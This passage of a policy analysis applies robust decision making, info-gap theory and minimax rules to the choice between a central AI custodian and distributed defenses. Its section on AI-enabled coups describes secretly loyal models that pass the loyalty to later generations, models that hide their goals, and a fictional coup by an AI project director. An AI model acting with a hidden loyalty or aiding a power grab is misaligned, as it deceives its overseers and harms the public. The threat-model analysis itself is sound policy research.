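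They are unsure how persuasive this is, for two reasons. RDM's developers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct value exists but people have not discovered it. And most RDM studies count possible futures, not possible probabilities. Exactly one future will happen, so the reply does not apply to those studies. Savage also objected that someone who assigns probabilities to the possible values of *p* can average them into a single value. Spreading belief evenly from 0 to 1 gives a *p* of 0.5, and an official who accepts that has the precise estimate that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

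The better reply is that RDM does not need to count the futures in which a strategy passes. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that "RDM does not determine the best strategy", and scenario discovery can identify the conditions under which a strategy fails without estimating how often it fails. The three analysts disagree about the share of futures in which central control passes, but they agree that it fails when *p* is above one third. That boundary follows from the losses and the limit, so changing how the futures are sampled does not move it. Sampling still affects which box an algorithm draws around a complicated failure region, so analysts should check that the box holds when the sampling changes.

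If this reply is right and the shares mean nothing, an official who knows only the boundaries still has to decide whether *p* or *q* is more likely to cross its boundary. At a limit of 40, central control is more likely than distributed defense to pass if a *p* of at most one third is more likely than a *q* of at most 0.4. An official may find that comparison easier than estimating *p*, especially with advice from people who have tested both systems. But it is still a judgment about probability, which RDM has only made simpler and more visible.

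### What researchers have done for AI

Most work connecting these methods to AI proposes using them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes the general case for using them in societies undergoing rapid change. It argues that expert predictions can undermine trust when surprise is certain, and that methods built around many models, learning and public deliberation could repair the "fractured conversations" between experts, decision-makers and the public. Such methods would suit the dispute over central AI control, where the parties disagree about both the facts and whom to trust with power. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces AI governance researchers to the simulation tools and explains how they might use them.

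A proposal published online in 2026 suggests an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures, possibly with a consultancy to adapt it for individual think tanks. Its example is a crisis over Taiwan, where the right policy depends on whether China blockades or invades, whether the chip factories survive, and what the US government has stockpiled. These possibilities produce too many combinations for a workshop that considers three or four scenarios. The proposal's author knew of nobody doing such work for AI governance.

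The proposal also identifies two problems that would affect a study of central control. If every think tank tests its plans in versions of the same model, they will all miss whatever the model leaves out, so their advice will fail in the same situations. And governments keep the most useful signposts secret for as long as they can, which may leave no time to respond when one becomes visible.

Mengesha applies RDM's reasoning to the safety policies of AI companies. These policies already include triggers, such as capability levels at which a company must add safeguards, but the triggers are mostly internal and cover one type of hazard at a time. The policies contain little about how organizations would work together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a shared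 set of scenarios. Each plan would list the triggers for action, the organization's response and the resources it had committed. Organizations might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act.

Such a registry could support either arrangement. Under central control, it would show in advance who would respond if inspectors lost access to the custodian. Under distributed defense, it could reveal that several organizations were relying on one another to act first. The proposal is untested, but Mengesha supports it with evidence from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and experimental games. In the games, players who did not know where a dangerous threshold lay stopped cooperating to avoid it.

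No published study appears to have used RDM to compare central with distributed control of AI. The square above is only a small exercise with invented losses and two uncertain quantities. A serious study would have to let attackers respond to the arrangement a government chose, so that the simulation produced *p* instead of taking it as an input. It would also have to model how quickly dispersed defenses improve and whether the officials watching the signposts would be free to act on them. Analysts would disagree about all of these, but they could run the simulation under rival assumptions and see which ones change the choice.

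## Info-gap theory: how much error a choice can tolerate

Info-gap theory measures how far wrong a single best estimate could be before a choice led to unacceptable harm. RDM instead starts with as many futures as analysts can simulate. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory from work on the reliability of mechanical structures. The name refers to the gap between what people know and what they would need to know to choose well.

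In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), Ben-Haim gives a reason to expect errors in any forecast of human behavior. People act on what they know, and nobody can know today what someone will discover tomorrow, so a model built from past behavior cannot fully predict what people will do. For example, an attacker might find a new way into the custodian's datacenter. Ben-Haim still wants analysts to use their models, and to work out how much error they can tolerate.

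### Estimates, widening sets and a limit

Ben-Haim's lecture notes, Technion's *Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020), start with a beam that has to carry an uncertain load. The engineer needs a model of the beam, a definition of failure and a description of the uncertainty. In the running example, the model is the set of formulas for expected harm. The analyst then adds three things:

1. A best estimate. Suppose that *p*, the chance that the custodian is compromised, is 0.02, the figure from the invented security review, and that *q*, the chance that dispersed defenses fail, is 0.10.
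2. A family of nested sets. The set *U*(*h*) contains every pair of values in which neither estimate is wrong by more than *h*. At *h* = 0 it contains only the estimates themselves, and each larger set includes all the smaller ones. The analyst doesn't have to say how large the true error is.
3. A limit, *L*, on acceptable loss, measured here as expected harm.

The robustness of an arrangement *c* is the largest error at which its expected harm, *H*, is sure to stay within the limit:

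robustness of *c* = max {*h* : [max over (*p*, *q*) in *U*(*h*) of *H*(*c*, *p*, *q*)] ≤ *L*}

Expected harm rises with *p* and *q*, so the worst pair in each set is the one where both estimates are too low by *h*. Central control then has an expected harm of 10 + 90(0.02 + *h*), or 11.8 + 90*h*. Setting this equal to *L* gives its robustness, and the same steps work for distributed defense:

- central control: (*L* − 10)/90 − 0.02
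- distributed defense: (*L* − 20)/50 − 0.10

The table gives the results for several limits. The figures for the mixed design are calculated on the assumption that the two failures are independent. "None" means that an arrangement exceeds the limit even if the estimates are exactly right.

| Limit on expected harm | Central control | Distributed defense | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | none | none |
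| 30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 60 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 70 | 0.65 | no limit | 0.85 |

A stricter limit on expected harm always leaves less room for error. An official who chose central control because its expected harm is 11.8, and set the limit at 11.8, would have no room for error.

### Why the preferred arrangement reverses

At the best estimates, central control has an expected harm of 11.8, against 25 for distributed defense. But each extra 0.01 of error adds 0.9 to central control's expected harm and only 0.5 to that of distributed defense. The two are equal at an error of 0.33, where *p* is 0.35, *q* is 0.43 and the expected harm is 41.5. Central control is more robust when the limit on expected harm is below 41.5, and distributed defense is when the limit is higher.

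If the failures are independent, the mixed design is never the most robust, although it is nearly so near the crossing. If the defenses always failed when the custodian was compromised, the mixed design would be slightly more robust than the others at limits between about 41 and 44.

Ben-Haim calls this pattern preference reversal and treats it as a general feature of choosing under uncertainty. His main example is the "innovation dilemma," in which a new option looks better than the familiar one but is much less well understood. He argues that the right choice depends on what the decision-maker needs, so they should keep the familiar option if it reliably meets that need and choose the new one if it can't.

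A custodian for advanced AI is an innovation in this sense, because nobody has run one. An official who cannot accept an expected harm above 20 has to reject distributed defense, which would exceed that limit even if the estimate of *q* were perfect. That leaves the custodian, which stays within the limit only if *p* is no higher than 0.11. An official who could accept 60 would do better with distributed defense, which stays within that limit until *q* reaches 0.80.

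The stricter official should choose central control, even though it can lead to a loss of 100, because the limit applies to expected harm and only central control can bring expected harm below 20. An official who refuses to risk the worst state should instead set a limit on the loss in every state, which leads back to Wald's minimax rule and to distributed defense.

Ben-Haim also defines *opportuneness*, the smallest error that would make a hoped-for outcome possible. If officials hope for an expected harm of 20, central control needs no error because its estimated harm is already below 20. Distributed defense could reach 20 only if *q* were 0 instead of 0.10, an error of 0.10. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options. That would favor central control at a limit of 41.5, where the two options tie, though officials who mainly worry about catastrophe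 may not care much that harm could be lower than estimated.

He also makes a bolder claim, that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even though the analyst used no probabilities to find it. He starts with a case in which the familiar option has a certain result. The familiar option is sure to succeed if that result is good enough. Otherwise it is sure to fail, so the innovation is at least as likely to succeed.

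In the running example, the claim holds if errors in *p* and *q* follow the same distribution. At a limit of 50, distributed defense can tolerate an error of 0.50 and central control one of 0.42, so distributed defense is at least as likely to stay within the limit. The claim can fail if people tend to misjudge *q* by more than they misjudge *p*. Ben-Haim also cites evidence that foraging animals and investors use robust strategies in settings where competition eliminates those who choose badly. That evidence comes from repeated choices, but a country might choose a custodian only once.

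### What moves the crossing

The crossing at 41.5 depends on the estimates. If the best estimate of *p* is 0.10 instead of 0.02, the two arrangements are equally robust at a limit of 32.5, where both tolerate an error of 0.15. More generally, when both estimates can err by the same amount, the crossing is at

32.5 + 112.5 × (estimate of *q* − estimate of *p*)

So raising the estimate of *p* by one percentage point lowers the crossing by a little over one point of harm. In the earlier example of Belief and Plausibility, two ways of converting the same panel's evidence into a probability gave 0.125 and 0.35. The crossing is at about 29.7 if *p* is estimated at 0.125. There is no crossing at 0.35, because distributed defense is then more robust at every limit that either arrangement can meet.

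The result also depends on how the analyst measures error. The table uses the original estimates of 0.02 and 0.10 and varies only how the sets widen.

| How the estimates may err | Limit at which the two arrangements are equally robust |
|---|---|
| *p* by twice as much as *q* | 30.1 |
| Both by the same amount | 41.5 |
| The odds of both failures multiplied by the same factor | 64.7 |
| Both by the same percentage | None below 70 |

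Allowing larger errors in *p* makes sense if officials know less about the custodian than about hospitals and software patches. Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance that it doesn't happen. One advantage of using them is that multiplying odds never produces a probability above 1. Percentages suit anyone who thinks experts are usually wrong by some factor, such as two or ten.

If errors are proportional to the estimates, central control is more robust at every limit from 25 up to 70, where distributed defense can no longer exceed the limit. At a limit of 41.5, for instance, *p* could be 17.5 times its estimate before central control exceeded the limit, while *q* could be only 4.3 times its estimate before distributed defense did. Proportional errors allow less absolute error in the lower estimate, because doubling 0.02 adds only 0.02, whereas doubling 0.10 adds 0.10.

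This seems backwards for a custodian. A very low estimate may be low because the reviewers missed something, and the error could then be enormous relative to the estimate. The shuttle's eventual loss rate was about 1,500 times NASA managers' estimate. Supporters of a custodian could also exploit the assumption that errors are proportional to the estimate, since a lower estimate of *p* would both improve the predicted outcome and shrink the uncertainty around it.

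### Sniedovich's objections and Ben-Haim's reply

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has argued for years that info-gap theory is unfit for the severe uncertainty it is meant to handle. Under such uncertainty the best estimate is poor, yet the analyst starts at that estimate, moves outward and stops at the first failure. His *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* compares robustness to the radius of the largest circle around the estimate within which the choice meets its limit. Mathematicians have known this quantity since about 1960 as the *radius of stability*, and they use it mainly to study small disturbances.

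Because info-gap theory considers only the failure nearest the estimate, it can rank a plan higher even if that plan fails for many more values of *p*. Suppose one plan breaks the limit only when *p* is between 0.05 and 0.06, and another breaks it whenever *p* is above 0.10. Starting from an estimate of 0.02, the first plan can tolerate an error of 0.03 and the second an error of 0.08, so info-gap theory ranks the second higher, even though it fails for 90 percent of the possible range of *p* and the first fails for only 1 percent.

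The running example has no isolated pockets of failure, because expected harm rises steadily with *p* and *q*, but Sniedovich's objection to the starting point still applies. Whether distributed defense is more robust at a limit of 35 depends on whether the analyst starts with a *p* of 0.02 or 0.10. If the evidence for both estimates is worthless, it gives no reason to prefer either answer.

Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is less original than it appears. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* describes the theory's robustness model as "a Maximin model in disguise". The formula above supports this, since its inner step finds the worst pair of values in each set.

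The whole formula is an instance of Wald's rule, applied to a game in which an analyst picks an arrangement and an error *h*, and an opponent then picks the worst pair of values in *U*(*h*). The analyst scores *h* if expected harm is within the limit and zero if it isn't. An arrangement's robustness is the highest score the analyst can guarantee with it.

Ben-Haim replies that the two methods require different information. An analyst using minimax has to specify a worst case, and there may be no sensible way to choose one if nobody understands the process well. Including everything that the laws of science allow would make the analysis too cautious to be useful. With info-gap theory, an analyst can choose a policy "without ever specifying how wrong the model actually is", according to a passage quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*.

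Sniedovich seems right about the mathematics and Ben-Haim about the practical difference. To apply minimax to expected harm, an official has to set an upper bound on *p*, which public evidence hardly supports. With info-gap theory, the official instead has to set a limit on harm, which depends on what society can bear, and could reasonably find that easier. But the quality of the theory's advice doesn't depend on whether the theory is new or a form of maximin, so the objection about the starting point matters more.

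Ben-Haim replies that Sniedovich's criticism is misplaced, because when nobody knows the largest possible error, it is useful to learn how much error a choice can tolerate. Analysts can trust a choice with low robustness only near their estimates, but they can trust one with high robustness over a wide range, so Ben-Haim rejects the description of the theory as local. He leaves it to the analyst to judge how much robustness is enough. He also quotes John Locke's remark that someone who refuses to believe anything uncertain is like a person who sits still and perishes for lack of wings instead of using their legs.

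Info-gap theory works well when one option is robust by any reasonable measure. At a limit of 70, distributed defense is acceptable for any value of *q*, so a bad estimate does no harm. The theory is less helpful at a limit of 40, where central control can tolerate an error of 0.31 and distributed defense one of 0.30. That narrow lead depends entirely on the analyst's initial estimates and how the errors were measured. To judge that 0.31 is enough, an official must also judge that a larger error is unlikely, and an official who couldn't estimate *p* may have no better basis for that judgment.

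As with RDM, analysts could avoid some of the difficulty by reporting the values at which each arrangement fails, which don't depend on anyone's best guess.

### Container inspections and border defenses

In *Inspections To Avert Terrorism*, Moffitt, Stranlund and Field (2005) used info-gap theory to study how many incoming shipping containers to inspect for a weapon when the probability of an attack is unknown. Their decision-maker wanted to guarantee a minimum level of expected utility, after accounting for the cost of inspections, over as wide a range of attack probabilities as possible. They found that inspecting more containers does not always increase this robustness, even though it always reduces the risk of a successful attack.

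An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 containers, and a weapon that gets through would cause a loss of 1,000. The delays from inspecting 50 containers cost 25, and those from inspecting 80 cost 64. Delay costs plus expected loss must not exceed 80.

| Containers inspected | Cost of delays | Left for expected loss | Highest attack probability within the limit |
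|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 25 | 55 | 0.11 |
| 80 | 64 | 16 | 0.08 |

Inspecting 80 containers leaves only a one-in-five chance that a weapon gets through, but the delays use up most of the loss that can be tolerated. A custodian could face the same problem if its security measures blocked so much useful work that society could tolerate little further loss from a theft.

Stranlund and Field (2006), in *On the Production of Homeland Security Under True Uncertainty*, divided a fixed budget between stopping attacks and limiting the damage from those that succeed. In their model, an attack may come through any of *N* identical pathways. The government defends *n* of them, chosen at random, and an attack on a defended pathway always fails. If a successful attack causes a loss *D*, which spending on mitigation reduces, the highest attack probability that keeps expected loss within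 a limit *L* is

*L* × *N* / [*D* × (*N* − *n*)]

They call this society's immunity. With 100 pathways, a loss of 50 and a limit of 10, for example, defending 40 pathways gives an immunity of 0.33, and defending 50 raises it to 0.40. Going from 70 to 80 defended pathways raises it much more, from 0.67 to 1, because each additional defended pathway removes a larger share of the openings that remain.

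Stranlund and Field conclude that a government should spend more on defense and less on mitigation as its budget grows. They also find that with a fixed budget, a government can gain immunity only by accepting a higher expected loss. The running example has the same trade-off, since central control can tolerate more error only if officials accept a looser limit.

The advice to move money toward defense would be risky if applied to AI. It assumes that attackers don't know which pathways are undefended, and a foreign intelligence service would try to find out. If it succeeded, defending 80 of 100 pathways wouldn't stop an attack, because the attacker could use one of the other 20. Mitigation, such as hospitals that can treat a new disease quickly, helps whichever pathway the attacker uses.

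Their approach does avoid Sniedovich's complaint about the starting point, because it measures immunity upward from zero and needs no best estimate. In the running example, this means comparing the highest acceptable *p* with the highest acceptable *q*, which are both 0.25 at a limit of 32.5. The crossing is at the same limit when the best estimates of *p* and *q* are equal. Leaving out the estimates therefore isn't neutral, because it ranks the arrangements as if the evidence put both risks at the same level.

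A later study is closer to the choice between guarding a custodian and strengthening other protections. In *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) examined how to divide public money between competing defense measures when the likelihood and outcome of a war are extremely uncertain. They concluded that seeking robustness would usually be preferable to maximizing expected utility, and that it would shift spending from some kinds of defense to others.

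### Info-gap and RDM on the same problem

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) applied both info-gap theory and RDM to the same choice between greenhouse gas emissions paths. They assumed the climate might respond abruptly once warming passed some threshold. They treated this response and several other quantities as uncertain, and allowed for people learning about the threshold over time.

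The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Both use sets of plausible futures and look for policies whose results don't depend heavily on which future occurs. Hall and colleagues found that the methods differ in the order of their steps, how they treat gains and losses, and how they handle imprecise information about probabilities. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though we can't tell from one climate problem how often the methods would agree on others.

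In the running example, the two methods also agree at some limits and disagree at others. At a limit of 30, both favor central control, which passes in the largest share of RDM's square of possible futures and is the most robust under the original info-gap estimates. At 50, both favor distributed defense. At 40, RDM favors distributed defense, while info-gap theory narrowly favors central control. At 60, RDM puts the mixed design slightly ahead, while info-gap theory favors distributed defense.

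Info-gap and RDM disagree at 40 because of the estimate of *p*. That estimate, 0.02, is far from one third, the value at which central control fails, while the estimate of 0.10 for distributed defense is closer to its failure point of 0.40. The RDM shares give central control no such advantage. An official with some evidence for the 0.02 estimate has a reason to prefer the info-gap answer here. Without that evidence, the official can rely only on the two failure points.

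## How bad each failure can be, and whether it can be undone

Those failure points follow from two invented losses, 100 for a compromised custodian and 70 for failed defenses. An official who distrusts every probability estimate still has to judge how bad each failure would be and how long it would last. A dictatorship that did a tenth of a pandemic's harm each year would do more harm in total if it lasted more than ten times as long.

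### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains in detail how a custodian's failure could become permanent. It concerns AI that is far more capable than the systems of early 2025 and surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

Such AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose refusal to cooperate can stop a coup. A leader wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. Forethought expects leaders to press for AI that obeys them personally. A head of state who commands the armed forces can justify asking that military AI follow orders, and the threat of war gives everyone a reason to hurry.

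AI could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI project could tell its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and each generation could pass that loyalty on until the military was using the systems. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Forethought thinks it would currently be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system without colleagues noticing, but much easier once AI does most of the development work.

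Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. They could use these capabilities to hack the military's systems, build weapons in secret, or plan a gradual takeover that stays close to the law. This is a problem for central control because a custodian's purpose is to restrict access, and tighter restrictions leave fewer people able to resist those who still have it.

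One of Forethought's fictional scenarios combines all three dangers. In 2030 the US puts all frontier AI development under one director, who gradually replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. He has this AI build a secret loyalty to him into every later system. Outside testers don't detect it because the project is so far ahead of everyone else, and the military deploys the systems. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, the director sends robots to surround the White House.

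Forethought argues that the leaders of such a coup could stay in power indefinitely. They could replace their allies with AI, so nobody close to them could turn on them. Strikes would achieve little if AI did the work. Their AI systems could keep pursuing the same goals far into the future. If their country led the world in AI by a wide enough margin, they might dominate other countries too.

This argument shows that AI could remove several of the usual ways dictatorships end, but not that it would remove all of them. For a dictatorship to be permanent, the AI would have to stay loyal for generations and no rival state could catch up. A loss of 100 seems fair for a permanent dictatorship, but it is probably too high for a stolen model or a coup that collapses within a few years.

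### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Dispersed capabilities might also lead to a catastrophe that no society could survive intact. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from metal, glass and a battery. A government that learned of this first could ban nuclear physics, but some students would work out why, and scientists abroad would discover the method independently. Even if only a tiny share of people wanted to destroy a city, they could destroy many.

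Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

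Of the dangers he describes, easy mass destruction is the most relevant to distributed defense, because it depends on how many people have the technology. The others are technologies that could reward the state that strikes first, tempt millions of people into small harms that add up, or cause a disaster nobody foresaw. Suppose each person with access has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using the technology for mass destruction. The chance of at least one attack is about 10 percent with 100,000 people, 63 percent with a million, and almost 100 percent with 10 million. Releases that spread the benefits of a capability could therefore also raise *q*.

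Bostrom estimates that if persuasion and screening halved the number of people who would use a technology capable of mass killing, the danger might fall by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether the technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and in the worst cases a single attacker would be enough to cause the catastrophe.

Bostrom concludes that a general solution would require both effective global governance and policing that can stop almost any individual in time. In his example of such policing, everyone wears a device around the neck that sends video and sound to be checked by AI and then by officers. He doesn't claim that the benefits of such a system outweigh its dangers, and he acknowledges that a world government would be a "single point of failure", since a regime that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

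His argument supports surveillance more directly than it supports a custodian for AI. In the bomb example, guarding the secret would only have delayed its discovery. A custodian would help as long as attackers could not get the same ability without its model. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

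### Defensive acceleration and resilience

Vitalik Buterin and Bostrom both want to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, a policy Bostrom calls differential technological development. He thinks it can delay a danger but can't remove it if protection stays much harder than destruction. In *d/acc*, Buterin cites Bostrom's wearable surveillance device as an example of extreme central control, and says he wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

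Buterin proposes strengthening defense partly by making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or factory would then have a strong financial reason to secure its computers, and regulators would not need to predict which attack was coming.

His more recent writing emphasizes concentrated power more. U.Today's *Ethereum's Buterin Reveals How to Fight 'Soulless' Centralization* (2025) describes his December 2025 essay arguing that the old checks on big business, big government and mass movements no longer work. According to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, his remedies include requiring technology to spread and letting people build products that work with a dominant company's system without its consent. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande,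 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which offers safety without taking away people's freedom. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* also treats a balance of power as the foundation of safety, though Meta has a commercial interest in wide access.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar policy for different reasons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience, meaning preparations that make harm from shocks less likely and less severe. They think nonproliferation, or restricting powerful AI to a few actors, is impractical because many organizations already know how to build it and costs keep falling. They also think nonproliferation is brittle, because a society that relies on keeping a model secret may have few other protections when the model leaks.

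*AI as Normal Technology* argues that the danger of biological weapons predates AI and that the same defenses, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, work with or without it. On cyberattacks, it argues that automated tools for finding flaws tend to favor defenders, who can find and fix the flaws first. In World Bank slides with the same title, Narayanan sums up society's preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

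Mythos has since provided some evidence about the cyber claim. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system. Attackers and defenders can both use the same list of flaws. One security expert quoted by Tapestry Networks (2026) thought that defenders could harden their systems by more than attackers could gain. But *Monday AI Radar 21* includes an estimate that releasing the weights of Mythos early in 2026 would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and possibly about $1 trillion.

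A trillion dollars is a little under 1 percent of a year's world output. Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation is more than 500 times as high. If the estimate is about right, a release of Mythos would have been a very expensive disaster from which the world could recover. The estimate is weak evidence about the harm from a later model that could help someone design a pathogen. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI might change human life more than any earlier technology has. If so, experience with earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how bad the failure of dispersed defenses could be.

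### Changing the loss from failed defenses

Narayanan and Kapoor's view would put that loss well below 70, and Bostrom's could put it near 100. The table shows how changing only this loss affects the choice between central control and distributed defense. Central control's largest regret is 80 in every row.

| Loss when defenses fail | Minimax prefers | Largest regret of distributed defense | Minimax regret prefers | Break-even *p* at *q* = 0.1 |
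|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Distributed defense | 20 | Distributed defense | 0.12 |
| 70 | Distributed defense | 60 | Distributed defense | 0.17 |
| 85 | Distributed defense | 75 | Distributed defense | 0.18 |
| 95 | Distributed defense | 85 | Central control | 0.19 |
| 100 | Neither | 90 | Central control | 0.20 |

Distributed defense is a better choice than central control under minimax only if the loss is below 100, and under minimax regret only if it is below 90. An official who thinks a pandemic could be almost as bad as a permanent dictatorship, with a loss between 90 and 100, would therefore choose distributed defense under minimax and central control under minimax regret.

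When the options are compared by expected harm, the severity of a failure of the distributed defenses matters less if those defenses are fairly reliable. Raising the loss from such a failure from 30 to 100 raises the break-even probability only from 0.12 to 0.20 at *q* = 0.1, but from 0.14 to 0.38 at *q* = 0.3. Comparing the worst expected harm over the earlier ranges (*p* up to 0.25 and *q* up to 0.30) is stricter, and distributed defense then beats central control only if the loss is below about 62.

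Suppose now that every arrangement can end in a loss of 100. Distributed defense loses 100 whenever its defenses fail, and the mixed design loses 100 if both failures happen. Minimax then ranks the three equally, but minimax regret still ranks the mixed design first, because its largest regret is 35, compared with 80 for central control and 90 for distributed defense.

The mixed design does so well here because it still loses only 45 when the defenses alone fail. That figure may be too low if dispersed attackers have become so much more destructive. An even blend of the other two arrangements would lose 55 in that state, but the mixed design would keep its lead until it lost 90 there, or 100 when only a custodian failed. Its lead therefore depends mainly on whether it can contain one failure at a time, and hardly at all on how much it loses when everything fails.

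### Which choice a government could reverse

Although nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, access through a company's own servers is much easier to end. According to the Stimson Center, the White House learned in June 2026 of a way around the safeguards on Fable, another Anthropic model, and put export controls on both Fable and Mythos for all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule so complicated that it withdrew both models entirely. The episode shows that a government can quickly reverse a decision to offer hosted access, and that a single order can affect every user. The Stimson Center warns that officials could use such measures as political leverage over companies.

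Central control looks like the more reversible choice, since a government that withholds a capability can still release it later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own when the alternative is irreversible and better information is expected.

The running example shows how large this value might be. Suppose *q* is 0.1, and *p* is equally likely to be one in thirty or three in ten. Central control then has an expected harm of 13 or 37, which averages to 25, the same as distributed defense. Now suppose the government will learn the right value of *p* before anything goes wrong. If it starts with a custodian, it can keep the custodian if *p* is low (13) and switch to distributed defense if *p* is high (25), for an average of 19. If it starts by releasing the capability, the expected harm stays at 25 whatever it learns.

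That advantage of 6 points assumes that the government can dissolve the custodian. If an unsafe custodian stays in place half the time despite attempts to dissolve it, the advantage falls to 3 points. If it always stays, there is no advantage. Keeping dispersed defenses ready for the switch also reduces the advantage. If the reduction is 5 points, as in the earlier adaptive plan, starting with a custodian is worthwhile only if attempts to dissolve an unsafe one would succeed at least five times in six.

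The custodians that most need to be dissolved may also be the most able to prevent it, because a faction that has captured a custodian controls its AI. Even without a coup, officials and companies that depend on an institution will defend it. Bostrom points out that the US and the Soviet Union both accepted that their nuclear weapons endangered everyone, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

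The option to contain a capability can also expire. In July 2026 Tapestry Networks reported that one expert expected hacking ability like Mythos's to be broadly available by the end of the year. If so, guarding Mythos would have delayed wide access by months, and the value of the delay would depend on what defenders did with it. Anthropic used the time to give key companies early access through Project Glasswing. In an early count relayed by Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, only one publicly cataloged software flaw could be tied directly to the program. The count may understate the program's work, because companies often keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it.

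Supporters of central control face a timing problem too. Bostrom argues that a government can't wait for a dangerous technology to appear before building the means to control it, because it might get only hours or days of warning. He suggests building the system early and leaving it mostly unused. But he concedes that even an idle surveillance system makes oppression more likely, so building one early carries some of the risk of using it.

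Narayanan and Kapoor divide their proposals into two groups. Early warning systems, whistleblower protection and defenses against known dangers should help whatever AI turns out to be like. Open releases and more competition would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing the second group cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course could stop the next release but would not undo earlier ones, which is a good reason to fund the defenses first.

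### When defenses fail together

A flaw shared by every layer of a distributed defense can defeat them all at once, which engineers call *common-cause failure*. Suppose an attacker has to get past five defenses, each with a 20 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about 1 in 3,000. Adding a 2 percent chance of a shared flaw that defeats all five raises the chance of total failure to just over 2 percent, more than 60 times as high. A sixth defense with the same flaw would barely reduce it.

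Shared software flaws are very common because millions of organizations run the same programs. IAPS cites Log4j, a software component with a flaw that put millions of systems at risk overnight when it was discovered in 2021. Two of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past decade, WannaCry and NotPetya, also exploited software flaws. An AI system that finds such flaws quickly could therefore compromise a hospital, a power company and a public health agency in the same week, even if the three had never worked together.

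Flaws that defenders share probably make the loss worse as well as more likely. When one hospital's computers go down, other hospitals can take its patients, but not if their computers are down too. An official who counts on resilience to keep the loss from failed defenses low should therefore ask how many defenders could fail on the same day.

Central control can create a shared weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor compare reliance on a few AI models to the early 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Forethought says that if one project designed all of an army's AI, a single flaw or hidden loyalty could affect every weapon. In a working draft, computer security writer ekr (2026) argues that people need both hosted and downloadable models from trusted providers to reduce the risk that a malicious model deceives them.

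Having several providers helps less if they make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, each ran a million tests. Each program was very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than if their errors had been independent. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. AI developers who train on similar data and hire from the same universities could easily share blind spots too.

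### Limiting what a compromised custodian can do

A government that can't estimate *p* may still be able to reduce the loss from compromise, and it can judge the effect using minimax and minimax regret, which don't require *p*. If it could guarantee that the loss would never exceed 70, central control would do at least as well as distributed defense under minimax. If it could guarantee a loss below 55, central control would also become the minimax regret choice, ahead of the mixed design.

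The guarantee is difficult to give because, under minimax, a safeguard that might fail leaves the worst case at 100, however unlikely the failure is. An official who ignores the possibility of failure is still making a judgment about probability, but it may be easier than estimating *p*, because people can test a safeguard and have used similar ones elsewhere.

Splitting a capability among several custodians, as in Bengio's network of laboratories, protects better against capture than against theft. Suppose there are three custodians, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised. If each has a full copy of the model, a thief needs only one of them, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 27 percent. A faction that captures one would still face two others with comparable AI, and the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1 percent. Forethought proposes similar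 divisions for the military, with several AI providers and no single person in command of enough AI weapons to seize power.

### Shared keys

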